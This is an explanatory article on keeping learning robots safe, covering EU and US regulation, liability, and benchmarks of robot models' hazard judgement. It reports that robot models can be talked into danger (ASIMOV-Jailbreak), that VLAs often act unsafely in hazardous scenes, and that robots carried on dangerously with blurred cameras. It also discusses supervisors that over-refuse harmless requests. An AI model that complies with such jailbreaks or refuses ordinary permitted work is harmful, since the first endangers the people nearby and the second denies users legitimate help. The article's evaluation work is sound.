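Rollback is quick for a cloud model, because the maker can switch versions in the data centre. A robot with an on-board model needs a copy of the old weights. For a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each, that copy takes 14 gigabytes, which is a manageable amount of storage. But restoring the weights doesn't restore the robot's memory. If the new version has spent a week adding to the robot's record of the household, the old version will start from a record it didn't produce and was never tested with. Qin and colleagues would therefore return the robot to an earlier signed state instead of only reinstalling earlier software.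 Where each robot learns on its own, the maker has to keep a separate earlier state for each one.

### What European law asks of a changing model

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements that machines must meet before they are sold in the EU. Unlike most earlier machinery law, it covers machines that learn. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a French briefing on occupational safety law, explains that the regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

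Makers may assess many machines themselves. However, they must use an outside assessor for six categories, according to *Regulation on machinery products*, the European Parliament's summary of the law. Two of the six concern learning, and the first covers separately sold safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The second covers machines with such systems built in.

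The duty therefore depends on what the learned part does. A VLA that only moves the kettle would probably not trigger the duty if a conventional circuit handles the emergency stop and the speed limit. A learned person detector that decides when the arm must stop might well trigger it. This gives makers a reason to keep safety functions out of the learned model, as Barez recommends.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so its meaning is still unclear. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery or also those that finished learning in the factory. Under the narrower reading, a maker could avoid outside assessment by freezing the person detector's weights, while the wider reading would cover almost every learned detector on the market.

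The regulation's technical annex adds duties that apply to changes after sale. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must record the decisions of its safety software and keep those data for a year, and it must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. An investigator could use the log to establish which person detector was running when the kettle tipped, but not necessarily which VLA, because the log covers only safety software.

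An update can also count as a "substantial modification", which makes whoever carries it out responsible as if they were the manufacturer. The definition covers only physical or digital changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that require certain kinds of new protective measures. A monthly retraining that the manufacturer planned from the start does not count, even if the new version behaves quite differently. If an integrator installs another company's model on the robot, that change is more likely to count.

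The kettle robot also may not count as machinery under the regulation, which excludes household appliances for domestic use where EU law on electrical or radio equipment covers them. A robot vacuum cleaner clearly fits that exclusion, but it is legally unclear whether a two-armed machine that carries boiling water does. The answer will determine whether the duties on self-evolving behaviour protect people at home or mainly those at work.

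The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add its own duties for high-risk systems, including learned safety components in machines, but the EU has postponed them. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2027 to systems built into products. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a briefing by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

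The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, does more than delay the rules for machinery. It removes machines from the AI Act's direct high-risk duties so that makers do not face two overlapping sets of rules. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes, lists the parts of the AI Act that must be carried over, including risk management, human oversight, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. One of the transferred articles requires makers of systems that continue to learn after sale to prevent a system's biased outputs from distorting what it learns next.

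Until then, a learning machine sold in the EU must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements. EUROGIP notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, which would give engineers a detailed way to show compliance. In the meantime, makers may use the AI Act's standards where these cover the same requirements.

### Standards for legged robots and China's identity codes

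ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main international safety standard for industrial robots and does not cover consumer products. It concentrates on the robot's protective functions and the work area around it. A factory that retrains a robot's vision-language-action (VLA) model can therefore keep much of its existing safety case if the stop functions, speed limits and fences stay the same and still suit what the robot now does. The standard gives little guidance on judging the retrained policy itself.

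Legged robots don't fit this arrangement well. In many humanoids, the balancing software needed for a safe stop is a learned policy, so updating it would directly change the safety function. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to work as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and a humanoid that collapses when it loses power would struggle to meet that requirement. An ISO group is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, but a draft places no duties on anyone, and the finished standard would cover workplaces, not homes.

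China has concentrated on identifying the machines. According to press reports from mid-2026, more than 28,000 identity codes had been issued to humanoid robots there. Like a car's chassis number, the code can help an investigator trace a robot to its maker, or help the maker find robots that need a recall. The code alone places no requirements on a model that changes after sale, since the robot keeps the same number under every version of its software. To track those changes, the registry would also have to record each update.

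### The American rule on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose approval most electronic devices need before sale, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models can't be imported or sold without an exemption, but shops may go on selling models that already have approval, and owners may keep using their robots (FCC, 2026). The FCC cited dependence on foreign supply chains and the danger that someone could spy through the robots or take control of them remotely.

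The rule applies to more than humanoids and robot dogs. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, explains that the rule covers mobile ground robots heavier than 4.4 pounds (two kilograms) that have sensors, a data connection and control software. Fixed industrial arms are exempt. A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of the cost of its components. That threshold rises to 75% in 2029, and parts from allied countries do not count toward it.

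The definition of a covered robot mentions model weights, whether they run on board or remotely, but coverage depends on the hardware. An American-built kettle robot could run a model trained anywhere, while a foreign-built one running an American model would need an exemption from the Department of War. This is an odd gap in a rule about remote control, because whoever supplies the weights can also change what the robot does.

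The listing would also have blocked changes to robots already approved. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lifts that block until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", including updates that keep a robot working, such as security fixes. It does not mention retrained policies. A policy retrained to spill less would seem to qualify, but one retrained to cook is harder to describe as mitigating harm. According to Sidley, the waiver does not cover hardware changes, so a maker could use it to fix a blind spot with new software but not with an extra camera.

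None of this tests whether the robot behaves safely around people. Cleary Gottlieb, another law firm, reports that the House of Representatives passed a defence bill in July that would further restrict purchases by stopping the Department of Defense from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China.

### Who answers for a scald

Suppose the kettle robot scalds a visitor. The owner gave the instruction, one company built the robot and another trained its model. The visitor cannot know whether the cause was a careless command, a badly placed camera or last week's update.

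In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes this easier for the injured person. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products sold after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the robot maker liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. If the defect lies in a model that the robot maker built in, the model's maker is also liable. The visitor can claim the full amount from either company, and the two then divide it between themselves.

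The directive also requires a court judging whether a robot is defective to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. A maker cannot escape liability by showing that the robot was safe when delivered if the defect came from an update the maker controlled, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the technical evidence is too complex for the visitor to prove the defect, the court must presume a defect once the visitor shows that one is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

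Whether the owner is liable depends mainly on national negligence law. An owner who ignored a warning and ordered the robot to pour tea beside a child could share the blame, but one who made an ordinary request for tea probably would not.

Licence terms mostly affect the companies' obligations to each other. Google DeepMind prohibits safety-critical uses of its reasoning model, so a robot maker that relied on the model to protect children could struggle to recover its costs. This prohibition does not remove the visitor's rights under the directive. In the United States, injured people rely mostly on state law, and the outcome is harder to predict.

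Records help resolve many of these disputes over who was at fault. Yang and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after its perception software misjudged the situation and its planner pulled over instead of staying still. The operator settled for several million dollars. If different companies had supplied the two programs, each could have blamed the other, and only a record of what passed between the programs could have shown who was right.

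### What an identity or an approval leaves out

Critics of registries object that a number on a robot's body does not identify the weights inside it. The objection partly applies to Qin and colleagues' digest too. The digest shows what the robot was allowed to do, but it stays the same when the weights change, so an investigator cannot tell from it which model was running. A maker can mostly solve this by logging a hash of the weights at every update and with every safety-relevant event. If the robot learns in service, the maker would also have to save the weights periodically, because a hash can only confirm that two copies match, and lost weights cannot be recovered from it.

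A more serious objection is that approval of one version is weak evidence that the next is safe. Retraining can improve the robot's grip on kettles but make it worse at noticing hands. European law leaves the maker much of the judgement about how much retesting an update needs, because it treats planned changes as part of the original product. Requiring an authority to approve every version separately would be safer in theory, but with monthly updates the authority would either delay updates or start approving them by habit. It could more sensibly approve limits that hold for every version, such as a maximum speed near people, and require new approval only when the maker wants to relax one. Those limits would still need to be enforced outside the model, so this form of deployment control works only if the maker has also built the kind of safeguards Barez wants.

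Small makers have a different complaint, because an outside assessment costs about the same however many robots a company sells. An illustrative €100,000 assessment would add €10 to the price of each robot in a run of 10,000 and €1,000 in a run of 100. The American exemption requires even more. According to Sidley, a company must provide the cost of parts, their suppliers, the company's owners, and its plans for hiring, factory space and investment in the United States, then file quarterly reports. A company with six employees may give up on the American market.

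A small maker can avoid some of this burden. It could buy a person detector and stop circuit that an assessor has already approved, and test mainly how they work in its robot. The EU's decision to put the AI requirements for machines into one law should also spare it a second assessment. But watching a fleet after each update does not cost a small company much less than a large one. A maker with 100 robots would also need 25 weeks to collect the 70,000 trips that a fleet of 10,000 makes in less than two days.

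## Can a learned model be relied on to recognise danger and refuse?

A maker that can't wait 25 weeks for evidence from its fleet can run the robot's model through a benchmark in an afternoon. The scores bear on the disagreement between Barez, who wants safety to hold even when the model is wrong, and Google DeepMind, which counts the model's judgement among its safeguards. Scores vary widely. In the company's own test, Google's newest supervising model resisted 99.5% of disguised dangerous requests. In another laboratory's simulations, six VLAs did something unsafe in 65% to 96% of runs after researchers added a hazard to an ordinary scene. Both results can be right because the tests covered different parts of a robot and different kinds of danger.

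### Knowing about a danger and judging an action

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, the successor to the benchmark that Sermanet and colleagues used for robot constitutions. No part of it involves moving a robot. Software turned hospital injury reports into 319 short written scenes, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth, and proposed an action for each, such as telling the grandmother. The model under test answered four multiple-choice questions about the most likely injury, its severity, how the action would affect the risk, and how severe the injury would be after the action. Five people labelled each scene.

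The benchmark also has 287 generated videos, each five to ten seconds long, in which a safe situation turns dangerous. A further part uses 164 pictures to test whether a model stays within the limits of its robot body.

| Task | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury | Text | 92.3% correct, average of three large models |
| Judge whether the risk is severe | Text | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
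| Judge what an action does to the risk | Text | 74% correct, top score |
| Judge the severity after the action | Text | 66% correct, top score |
| Find the last moment to intervene | Video | Within half a second in 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Point only to objects the robot may handle | Pictures | 38.6% to 75% of answers broke a rule |

The three large models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. They are about a year old, and newer models may well score higher. The drop from the first row to the third is more informative than any single score. A model can name the most likely injury and still misjudge whether moving the mug ten centimetres makes that injury less likely. A robot has to judge the effect of its own action in this way before every risky movement.

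The models recognised risks less accurately in video than in text. Accuracy fell by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40% for GPT-5, but by much less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's estimate of the last useful moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average, in which time a child walking at one metre per second covers 75 centimetres. Gemini tended to intervene early rather than late, which is the better error if it only causes an unnecessary pause.

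The picture test gave each model rules about its body. One rule limited each arm to 10 kilograms, required both arms for anything from 10 to 20 kilograms, and forbade anything heavier. The model then had to point to the objects it could handle, and Jindal and colleagues counted a violation if any point landed on a forbidden object. Rules about the shape and type of gripper were among the hardest for the best models. Text from the web rarely covers this, since few people have written about how a two-fingered clamp handles an off-centre weight.

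Training quickly improved a Gemini robotics model. The team fine-tuned it on 200 more examples with step-by-step reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to penalise violations. It then broke fewer rules than any of the large models in the comparison, and its written reasoning became half as long. But the training examples were made the same way as the test, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of hazard.

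The scores probably overstate the models' ability somewhat. Jindal and colleagues removed written scenes on which the human raters disagreed, and videos in which the raters' chosen moments were more than about a second apart. This makes the answers trustworthy but leaves out ambiguous cases that a robot would also meet in a kitchen. The smaller models, which are the ones fast enough to run inside a robot, generally did worse than the large ones. Jindal and colleagues present closing these gaps as a step toward meeting standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, and do not claim that any model meets them.

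### Refusing through a supervisor

Google DeepMind's newer benchmarks test the supervisor, the reasoning model that directs the VLA. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada announced in July 2026, tests whether the supervisor can predict if a task is possible, in addition to the refusals and requests for help already mentioned. If someone told the kettle robot to put a 12-kilogram pot on a high shelf, a good supervisor would compare the pot's weight with the arms' limit and the shelf's height with their reach. If it could not tell whether the pot was full, it would ask.

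Hansen and Xu add that the benchmark tests whether the supervisor keeps monitoring its surroundings. Neither announcement gives a score, and both leave the details to a technical report. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), which matches existing benchmarks to the abilities a robot needs, says this one tests decisions about payload, reach and uncertainty, and about whether to stop or continue. For responding to danger in time, it lists ASIMOV-2.0's videos and a simulated test called RT-Safe, but notes that neither measures the whole delay on a robot, from the camera to the motors.

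A supervisor could score well on uncertain cases by asking about every case, so that score means little without a count of unnecessary questions. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends reporting the number of clarifying questions and human interventions in tests of whether robots do what people intend, and it would be sensible to report both when testing supervisors too.

ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released in November 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2.5, measures how well a model resists people who try to talk a robot into doing something dangerous. Press reports give two different sets of results. According to Infobae, the supervising model Gemini 4 Argon scored 99.5% for "resistance", compared with 82% for the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News, citing Ars Technica, reports a "safety rate" of 98.8%, compared with 73.5%. Both outlets attribute their figures to the company behind the models, and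 neither explains how the two measures differ.

UA.News puts the dataset at 1,500 prompts, so an 8.5-point difference for the same model is very unlikely to be chance. The two pairs of figures probably reflect different subsets of the prompts or different scoring rules, but until that is clear, the lower pair is safer to plan with. On 1,500 prompts, 98.8% would mean 18 failures and 99.5% would mean seven or eight.

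The failure rate fell by a factor of 22 on one measure and 36 on the other, between models that Google announced less than four months apart. Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the figures, though the dataset is open, so other researchers can try to do so.

The scores have two other limits. They describe a language model's decision to refuse, and an attacker who could reach the VLA directly would bypass that model. Neither press account gives the refusal rate for harmless requests. A supervisor that refused every instruction containing the word "knife" would resist many attacks, but it would also refuse harmless cooking requests.

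### Ordinary requests in dangerous scenes

A robot that refuses every malicious order can still cause harm while carrying out an ordinary one, such as pouring tea when a child's hand is beside the mug.

Some failures occur even when no hazard has been added to the task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, in which Fan and colleagues checked recordings of simulated robots against rules about what may happen and in what order. Policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18% to 28% of runs. In RoboCasa's simulated tasks, 38% to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule. A manufacturer that counted only completed tasks would have recorded those runs as successes, although breaking a rule is not the same as causing an injury.

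In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made ordinary simulated scenes harder by adding one hazardous object to each. The instructions stayed the same, and the robot could still do its job safely. They tested six VLAs, including OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, ten times per scene and counted the runs in which a particular harm occurred, such as damage to the robot or misuse of a dangerous item.

The researchers deliberately chose the object's initial position, and with the object there, 38.7% to 57.0% of single runs were unsafe, depending on the model. After they tuned the position to each model, the range was 64.9% to 95.5%. These higher rates come from searching for the worst arrangement, so they don't predict how often accidents would happen in a kitchen where objects are left lying around by chance.

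More capable models were not safer. An improved version of OpenVLA completed 97.1% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 76.5% for the original. It was also unsafe in 90.5% of the hazardous runs, compared with 64.9% for the original. π0.5 had the highest unsafe rate of all. Part of the reason may be that a clumsy robot is less likely to reach the hazard. Zhang and colleagues found that most unsafe runs happened while the robot was carrying out its task, not because the policy had broken down.

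The researchers repeated the test on real Franka arms running π0 and π0.5. The robots placed a cup, a carrot or a pear on a bowl, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. When the researchers laid a knife on the target object or stood cups in the arm's path, the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. This figure is rough because each task had ten trials. Nine failures out of ten would be compatible with a true failure rate from about 55% to almost 100%. Running more physical trials is also expensive. *When the World Is the Test Suite* mentions an evaluation of another model in which real-robot tests were stopped after unsafe actions damaged the hardware.

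A distance filter like the one described earlier could have kept the arm away from the cups. It would have had more trouble with the knife, because the knife lay on the object the filter had to let the hand touch.

In support of the training view, Zhang and colleagues also found that the internal signals of π0 differed between safe and unsafe runs. This suggests that the network encodes some information about the hazard even when the robot's movements do not reflect it. They trained a small second network, SimpleVLA-Guard, to read those signals and halt the robot.

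| | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs without the guard | 90.9% | 98.3% |
| Unsafe runs with the guard | 31.4% | 46.7% |
| Loss of success on ordinary tasks | 4.1 points | 10.0 points |

The guard prevented about half of the harm even on tasks outside its training data, with moderate downsides, but it missed almost half. Because it depends on the policy's internal signals, a maker would have to check it and probably retrain it after every update to the VLA.

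None of the six VLAs had a supervisor, and behaviour cloning did not train them to avoid a knife. The results are therefore weak evidence about a complete system such as Google's. They do show that a VLA is unsafe as the last safeguard, and that a complete system's refusal scores are not good evidence of safety until the system has been tested in scenes like these.

### Independent trials and blurred cameras

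Robocurve, which evaluates physical AI in real conditions, gave AI-controlled robots dangerous tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of flammable material on a hob. According to Știrile ProTV, citing the newspaper Metro, the robots exceeded the threshold of acceptable risk in 27% of the tests. When the researchers blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%.

Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*, relaying the Telegraph, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll on safety grounds but put a can on a lit burner and a utensil in a toaster. This fits the ASIMOV-2.0 results. The request and the picture together make violence against a baby obvious, while the danger of the can depends on what is in it and what heat does to it.

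The 27% can't carry great weight, because the press accounts don't give the number of trials, the threshold or the results for each model. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon are also different models. If Robocurve ran 100 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 37%. Still, the 27% comes from tests on physical robots by a tester that did not build the model, and neither is true of the 99.5%.

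The effect of blurring is more worrying. A person who can't see what is on the table slows down or wipes their glasses, but these robots apparently carried on and acted more dangerously. A home robot will also get bad images without any attacker, from steam, grease on the lens or a dark hallway.

Part of this problem has a simple fix outside the model. Ordinary code can measure how sharp an image is without identifying anything in it, and stop the robot when the sharpness falls below a limit. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid near people, includes a similar rule that stops the robot when the camera is off. Its other fixed rules cover low battery, the edge of the workspace and the distance to a person. One limits the robot to 30% of full speed when someone is less than a metre away.

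The same paper separates these from rules whose trigger or response depends on meaning, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first, because no single sensor reading shows that a blade is pointing at a hand.

### Why one failure in 200 is not a failure rate per hour

A refusal rate of 99.5% means one failure in 200 dangerous requests. A robot that received one such request a day would accept about two a year. Functional safety engineers would find that figure hard to use, because their limits are in failures per hour. The conversion is

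$$f = r\,(1-p)$$

where $f$ is the number of dangerous requests the robot accepts per hour, $r$ is the number it receives per hour, and $p$ is the share it refuses. ASIMOV-Jailbreak estimates $p$. It contains no information about $r$, which depends on who lives in the house.

The last column of this table shows how rare dangerous requests would have to be for the robot to stay below one failure in a million hours, the upper limit on the failure rate for PL d.

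| Refusal rate | One failure in | Failures a year at one request a day | Longest acceptable frequency for PL d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.5% | 4 requests | 97 | One request in 30 years |
| 82% | 6 requests | 66 | One request in 21 years |
| 98.8% | 83 requests | 4.4 | One request in 16 months |
| 99.5% | 200 requests | 1.8 | One request in 7 months |

A weak refusal rate could therefore look excellent per hour in a home where nobody tries to misuse the robot, while a very good one could look terrible in a home with a teenager who often tries. A maker that quotes only $p$ leaves out how often people attempt misuse.

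IEC 61508 has a second scale, measured in failures per demand, for protective functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, one failure in 200 would fall within SIL 2, which runs from one in 100 to one in 1,000. But this benchmark result would not show that a model meets SIL 2, because the standard also requires evidence that the designers avoided built-in faults, and nearly all of a neural network's failures are built in. The benchmark's makers also selected its prompts rather than sampling what people say to robots at home.

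Built-in faults are dangerous because a request that works once will often work again, on every robot with the same weights. If every attempt instead had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need 139 tries for an even chance of succeeding. Zhang and colleagues' data show that failures also cluster in physical scenes. OpenVLA was unsafe in 38.7% of single runs with the hazard in its initial position. If the runs had been independent, five tries per scene would have produced at least one unsafe run in 91% of scenes. The actual figure was 49%, so the model failed repeatedly in some scenes and hardly ever in others. The average therefore understates the risk to a family whose kitchen resembles a scene where the model failed repeatedly.

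A benchmark of 1,500 prompts is also too small to support an industrial claim. If a model refused every prompt, the result would establish with 95% confidence only that it fails less than once in 500 requests. At one dangerous request a day, the model would have to fail less than once in about 42,000 requests to stay within PL d. To demonstrate that, a manufacturer would need about 125,000 refusals in a row and would have to repeat the test with new requests after each update.

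### What follows for the four views

The evidence supports Barez's central claim. No published result comes near the reliability that engineers require of a safety function. The models do worst with hazards in ordinary scenes and with poor images, both of which occur in homes even without an attacker. A learned model should not be the only safeguard against a robot hitting someone.

It doesn't follow that refusals are worthless. Where no filter covers a hazard, a supervisor that catches 199 dangerous requests in 200 is a great deal better than nothing. Google DeepMind's layered framework relies on other safeguards to catch part of what remains. If they miss a share $m$ of the dangerous acts that the supervisor accepts, the formula becomes

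$$f = r\,(1-p)\,m$$

Controlling how the robot is deployed can reduce $r$, for example by letting it take orders only from adults in the household. Suppose this cuts dangerous requests from one a day to one a month, the supervisor refuses 99.5% of them, and limits on speed, force and tools stop half of the rest. A single robot would then do something dangerous about once in 33 years. A fleet of 10,000 would do so 300 times a year, which is still too many if each act scalds someone, though perhaps tolerable if most only break cups.

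In ASIMOV-2.0, written reasoning reduced rule violations, particularly in small models, which modestly supports the case for explanations. A tester who can read why a robot refused may also notice that it reacted to the word "knife" and not to the hand, but this is useful only if the text reflects the real cause of the refusal.

The value of $m$ is still unknown, but it would be close to 1 if a fogged camera caused both the supervisor and the filter to fail. An independent laboratory could measure it by testing complete robots in mock kitchens, using dummy hands that record heat and force. It would run the same scenes with neither safeguard, with only the outside filter, with only the learned supervisor, and with both. Most of the instructions should be ordinary and some should be dangerous. Others should look suspicious but be harmless, to detect robots that refuse too much. The laboratory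 would degrade the cameras in some runs and keep the scenes secret from the makers.

Suppose a test used 2,000 hazardous scenes, and the filter and the supervisor each missed 200 of them alone. If their failures were unrelated, about 20 scenes would get past both. If nearly 200 did, the supervisor would add almost nothing, and Barez would be right to leave it out of the safety argument. A result near 20 would justify counting the supervisor's judgement as a separate layer of protection, provided the result held for each new version. To turn either result into a failure rate per hour, makers would also have to count how often such scenes and requests occur in real homes, and that data can only come from robots already in service.

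## Can a robot keep learning in service and stay safe?

Robots in service meet hazards that they never met in the laboratory, and they could learn from them. After a month in one home, the kettle robot has dealt with a worn handle, steam on its lens and a toddler underfoot, but if its policy is frozen, it learns nothing from these events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that a fixed training set may never include safety-critical failures and rare faults. It concludes that a model should adapt by itself, in real time, to the place where it works.

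The objection to learning in service is that the maker hasn't tested the changed policy. Months of good behaviour are evidence about an earlier policy that the robot no longer uses. Qin and colleagues point out that engineers can't treat this drift as a defect to remove, because people buy a learning robot so that it will change.

Both arguments rest on correct facts. The dispute is over whether another part of the robot can stay fixed while the policy changes, and how much of the danger that part can guard against.

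### Learning to walk through a forest

*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) describes CogRun, a system for robots that learn where there is no network, such as in forests and disaster areas. CogRun is a form of runtime assurance in which the monitored controller keeps learning. It runs entirely on one NVIDIA Jetson computer that draws 30 watts.

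A learning agent proposes an action 20 times a second and adjusts its network as results come in. The navigation network has about 180,000 weights, compared with seven billion in OpenVLA, which is partly why the robot can train it on board. A safety agent, which never learns, uses conventional planning software to compute a cautious action 200 times a second. A coordinator checks the robot's state and decides which action reaches the motors. Only the safety agent and coordinator run on the main processor. The learning agent runs on the graphics processor, so a slow training step doesn't delay a safety intervention.

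Cai and colleagues define the safe set as

$$\mathbb{S} = \{\, s : -c \le C s \le c \,\}$$

where $s$ is the list of measurements that describe the robot's state, $C$ selects the quantities that matter, and $c$ contains their limits. In the forest, the nearest obstacle had to be at least 1.2 metres away and the body of the four-legged robot between 15 and 45 centimetres above the ground. The coordinator then applies one rule:

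$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{learning}} & \text{if } s \in \mathbb{S} \\ a_{\text{safety}} & \text{if } s \notin \mathbb{S} \end{cases}$$

The robot stores the learning agent's own attempts in one buffer and the safety agent's interventions in another. Every training batch draws on both, so the network keeps training on interventions even when they become rare. Within each buffer, the software gives priority to experiences that resemble the present situation, are recent, or are of a common type.

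The rescues also influence the robot's movements directly:

$$a_{\text{learning}} = (1-\eta)\,a_{\text{actor}} + \eta\,a_{\text{experience}}, \qquad \eta = \min\{s^\top P s,\ 1\}$$

The network supplies $a_{\text{actor}}$, and $a_{\text{experience}}$ is a weighted average of the safety agent's actions in similar situations. The matrix $P$ describes the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safe set, and $\eta$ rises from 0 at its centre to 1 at its surface. The network's action has a weight of three quarters halfway to the surface and zero at the surface.

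This should keep the robot away from the edge most of the time, but averaging good actions can produce a bad one. If the robot once passed a tree on the left and once on the right, the average of the two actions would steer it into the tree.

The main test took place on a forest path scattered with rounded stones. Each design made 20 trips in a row while it learned to turn camera images and body measurements into movement. A dead zone is ground that the robot can reach but can't handle.

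| Design | Lost balance | Collided | Entered a dead zone | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogRun | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Real-DRL | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Model predictive shielding | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Runtime Learning Machine | 6 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

The last figure is a correction. The paper prints "118/20", and the other columns imply 11.

All three rivals also had a safety backup, yet each fell or hit something on nine or ten of its 20 trips. So a backup controller is not enough by itself, and much depends on when it takes over and what the learner learns from it. CogRun's 20 trips without a collision are encouraging, but they are a small sample. Even if the trips were independent, the result would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%, and trips within one learning run are not independent. Two of the three rivals are also earlier designs by Cai and Mao.

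Cai and colleagues also simulated an off-road vehicle, in five runs of 60 trips per design. Choosing memories by relevance raised the reward, and blending in past rescues raised it further. They ran the simulation on a powerful desktop computer and reported rewards, not accidents, so the results support the learning method more than the claim of safety.

### Recovery from outside the safe set

The rule as printed hands over control after the robot has left the safe set, which is later than a Simplex design would. It can work only if there is enough room between the edge of the safe set and an accident.

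A robot probably has enough room to stop for obstacles. Assuming the same 3 m/s² braking and 0.1-second delay as in the earlier stopping-distance calculation, it can cross the 1.2-metre line at up to 2.4 m/s and still stop before it hits a tree. If a person is walking toward it at 1 m/s, the limit falls to about 1.6 m/s.

There is much less margin for error with balance. A robot whose body has sunk to 15 centimetres may already be falling, and no planner can then keep it upright. It could also tip sideways while its height was still within limits, because the forest safe set did not limit tilt. The simulated vehicle's safe set did limit how fast it could pitch and roll.

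In general, recovery requires that

$$\text{Reach}_\delta(\mathbb{S}) \subseteq R$$

where $\delta$ is the longest time between leaving the safe set and the safety agent's first effective command. The left side contains every state the robot could get into within that time, whatever the learning agent does. $R$ is the set of recoverable states, as in Simplex. Cai and colleagues say that the safety agent uses methods with verifiable guarantees, but they don't prove this inclusion for their robot. Engineers could secure it by drawing $\mathbb{S}$ well inside $R$, at some cost in usefulness.

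The one failed trip points to another gap, which is that a safeguard can only react to what it measures. Leaves can hide a hole, and a robot standing over one may have correct values for both obstacle distance and body height.

### What robots have gained from experience

Developers of VLAs have mostly learned from experience in batches, with engineers between the robot and its new weights. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, describe RECAP, the reinforcement learning method that Physical Intelligence published in November 2025. Robots attempt a task, sometimes with a person stepping in to correct them, and a person then marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward at step $t$ of an attempt that ends at step $T$ is

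$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and it failed} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

with $C_{\text{fail}}$ a large number. A second network learns to estimate how many steps remain until success. If an action leaves the robot sufficiently better off than that estimate predicted, the software labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise negative. The VLA trains on both kinds with their labels, and in use the robot asks it for positive ones.

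On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In box assembly, however, successes per hour fell after the first round of learning and doubled only after the second. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the original pretrained model instead of the latest version because they found this avoids drift.

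*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the attempts of up to 96 two-armed robots and needed no new demonstrations or corrections after an initial phase. Its method, FERT, trains only on successful attempts but uses failures to choose which moments to train on more often. It takes up to three seconds of video and joint positions from shortly before a failed attempt ended and finds the most similar moments in successful attempts. The tests used two robots that had contributed no data, with 120 trials per task.

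| Task | Robots that learned | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 85.8% | 98.3% |
| Plugging in a charger and moving a phone | 16 | 60.0% | 97.5% |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| Packing a phone box | 96 | 79.2% | 98.3% |

These are large gains, but experience can also make a policy worse, so a maker can't assume that every update is an improvement. With only eight robots, learning made performance on stool assembly and phone packing worse than it had been at the start. With 16 robots and the search for similar moments switched off, phone packing dropped to 64.2%.

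People still labelled every attempt, reset the scene and watched for danger. *SOP* (2026) and *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describe similar loops in which robots supply data to train a shared policy and receive new versions of it.

A robot may get some of the benefit without changing in service. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports Physical Intelligence's claim that a single general model, π0.7, matches the specialist models trained with RECAP on laundry, espresso and boxes. A maker can test such a model before delivery. *Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) freezes the policy and lets it look up new demonstrations in a growing collection, which saves about 24 hours of GPU time per task. The weights don't change after testing, but the collection poses the same testing problem as a robot's memory.

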